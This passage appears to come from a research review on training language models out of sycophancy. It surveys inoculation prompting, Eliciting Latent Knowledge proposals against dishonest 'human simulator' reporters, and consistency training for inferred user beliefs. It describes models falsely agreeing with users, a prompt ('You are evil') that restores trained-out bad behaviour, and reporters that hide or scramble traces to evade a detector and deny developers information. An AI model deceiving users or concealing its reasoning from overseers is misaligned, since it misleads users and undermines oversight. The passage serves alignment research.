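The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly left false agreement unchanged or increased it, which is further evidence that praise and false agreement are separate behaviours. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction that strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training, though for sycophancy the strength of this effect predicted success only moderately well (a correlation of 0.57). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which studied harmful advice among other traits, found that many inoculation prompts failed to bring out the trait at all.

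Inoculation also doesn't erase what the model has learned. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious. Their ordinary replies were almost always harmless, but a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily restored the bad behaviour. If sycophancy works the same way, a user who writes "assume I'm right" might accidentally restore it.

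Wichers and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to later work. Reinforcement learning matters most for a policy learning to please its raters, because the policy finds new ways to please them instead of copying a fixed set of replies. They measured only how often the models agreed with wrong solutions and how accurate they were when the user proposed none, so it is unclear how well the inoculated models recognised a correct solution.

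### Removing the model of the rater

All these methods let the policy keep its knowledge of people. Removing that knowledge would be more thorough. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the human simulator has to contain a model of what people believe, but the direct translator, which reports honestly, doesn't. Penalizing a reporter for containing such a model might therefore steer training towards the direct translator.

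The organisation behind that report received 197 proposals in a contest for solutions, and one that earned an honourable mention aimed for "mind-blindness". The developers first train a separate model to predict a person's answers and explanations. A detector then tries to reconstruct that model's activations from the reporter's activations. Training rewards the reporter for correct answers and penalises it whenever the detector succeeds. The proposer argued that a dishonest reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people, but would struggle to simulate a person without leaving traces in its activations.

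The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to this family of ideas, a human simulator that runs in scrambled form. Suppose that simulating a person takes 10 units of computation, scrambling adds 5, and the honest reporter's direct translation takes 100. Training that favours solutions needing less computation would then produce the scrambled simulator rather than the honest reporter. The detector would find nothing, because unscrambling the simulation can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

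Two related ideas won prizes because they withstood the counterexamples known at the time, but the organisation found new ones:

- **Compress what the reporter sees.** Another model condenses the predictor's state so that it can still answer questions but no longer reveals what the camera showed, and hence what a person would believe. But the most efficient compressor might itself simulate a person, keep that person's likely beliefs and discard everything else. The reporter would then inherit the person's mistakes.
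- **Limit how much the reporter looks at.** A penalty for using many of the predictor's activations should favour the direct translator if the truth takes fewer activations to read than the camera's view does. But for some questions, it takes fewer to work out what a person will believe.

The organisation doubts that the first of these failures is always computationally feasible. It expects that a real compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. A penalty on detectable traces of the rater's beliefs also rewards a policy as much for hiding those traces as for not having them. If the policy hid them, developers would lose a way to see what information it has.

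### Why an assistant has to understand people

An assistant that couldn't tell what people think would also be less useful. The user who thinks that 18 − 12 is 5 may have counted from 13 to 17 and left out 18, and a model has to work this out to explain the mistake. Understanding people helps a model interpret a vague question, choose an explanation that a beginner can follow, and notice when someone wants information instead of reassurance. Besides, pre-training on human text would keep teaching the model what people believe.

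So it makes more sense to let a user's beliefs shape the explanation but change the conclusion only to the extent that they are evidence. Consistency training on outputs doesn't make this distinction, because it trains the model to reproduce its whole reply to the clean prompt. That does no harm when the reply is a multiple-choice answer, but in a tutoring conversation it would teach the model to leave out the remark about counting. A version for open-ended replies could compare only the conclusions.

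### From stated to inferred beliefs

Most of these methods require a stated opinion that developers can add to or remove from the prompt. But a user's views may be spread across two weeks of messages or a stored profile, with no single sentence to remove.

| Method | Stated opinions | Views the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Nearly removed agreement with false sums in larger models | Modest reduction on opinion questions |
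| Consistency training | Clear gains in Gemma, small ones in Gemini | Not tested |
| Imagining the opposite | Near zero in most models | Not tested |
| Ablating opinion heads | Large reduction | Most of the same heads respond to a described answer, but nobody has tested unexpressed views |
| Steering assumptions | Little effect on factual answers | Less validation of users whom the model takes to want it |
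| Inoculation prompting | Reduction that depends on the wording | Not tested |

The missing tests matter more as models get better at inferring what users believe. Suppose a fifth of mistaken users state their opinion, and a model defers to half of the opinions it knows about. If it can infer the opinions of a tenth of the other users, it defers in 14% of conversations with mistaken users (10% from stated opinions and 4% from inferred ones). Training that stops deference only to stated opinions cuts this to 4%. If the model later learns to infer half of the unstated opinions, the rate rises to 20%, higher than before the training.

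Developers could extend consistency training by pairing the same question with different user profiles or past conversations and training the model to reach the same conclusion each time. They would have to vary every kind of clue the model can use to infer a user's views, and a model that is better at inferring them can use more kinds. To check whether the training generalizes, they could train on some kinds of clue and test on others, and include users whose inferred views are correct.
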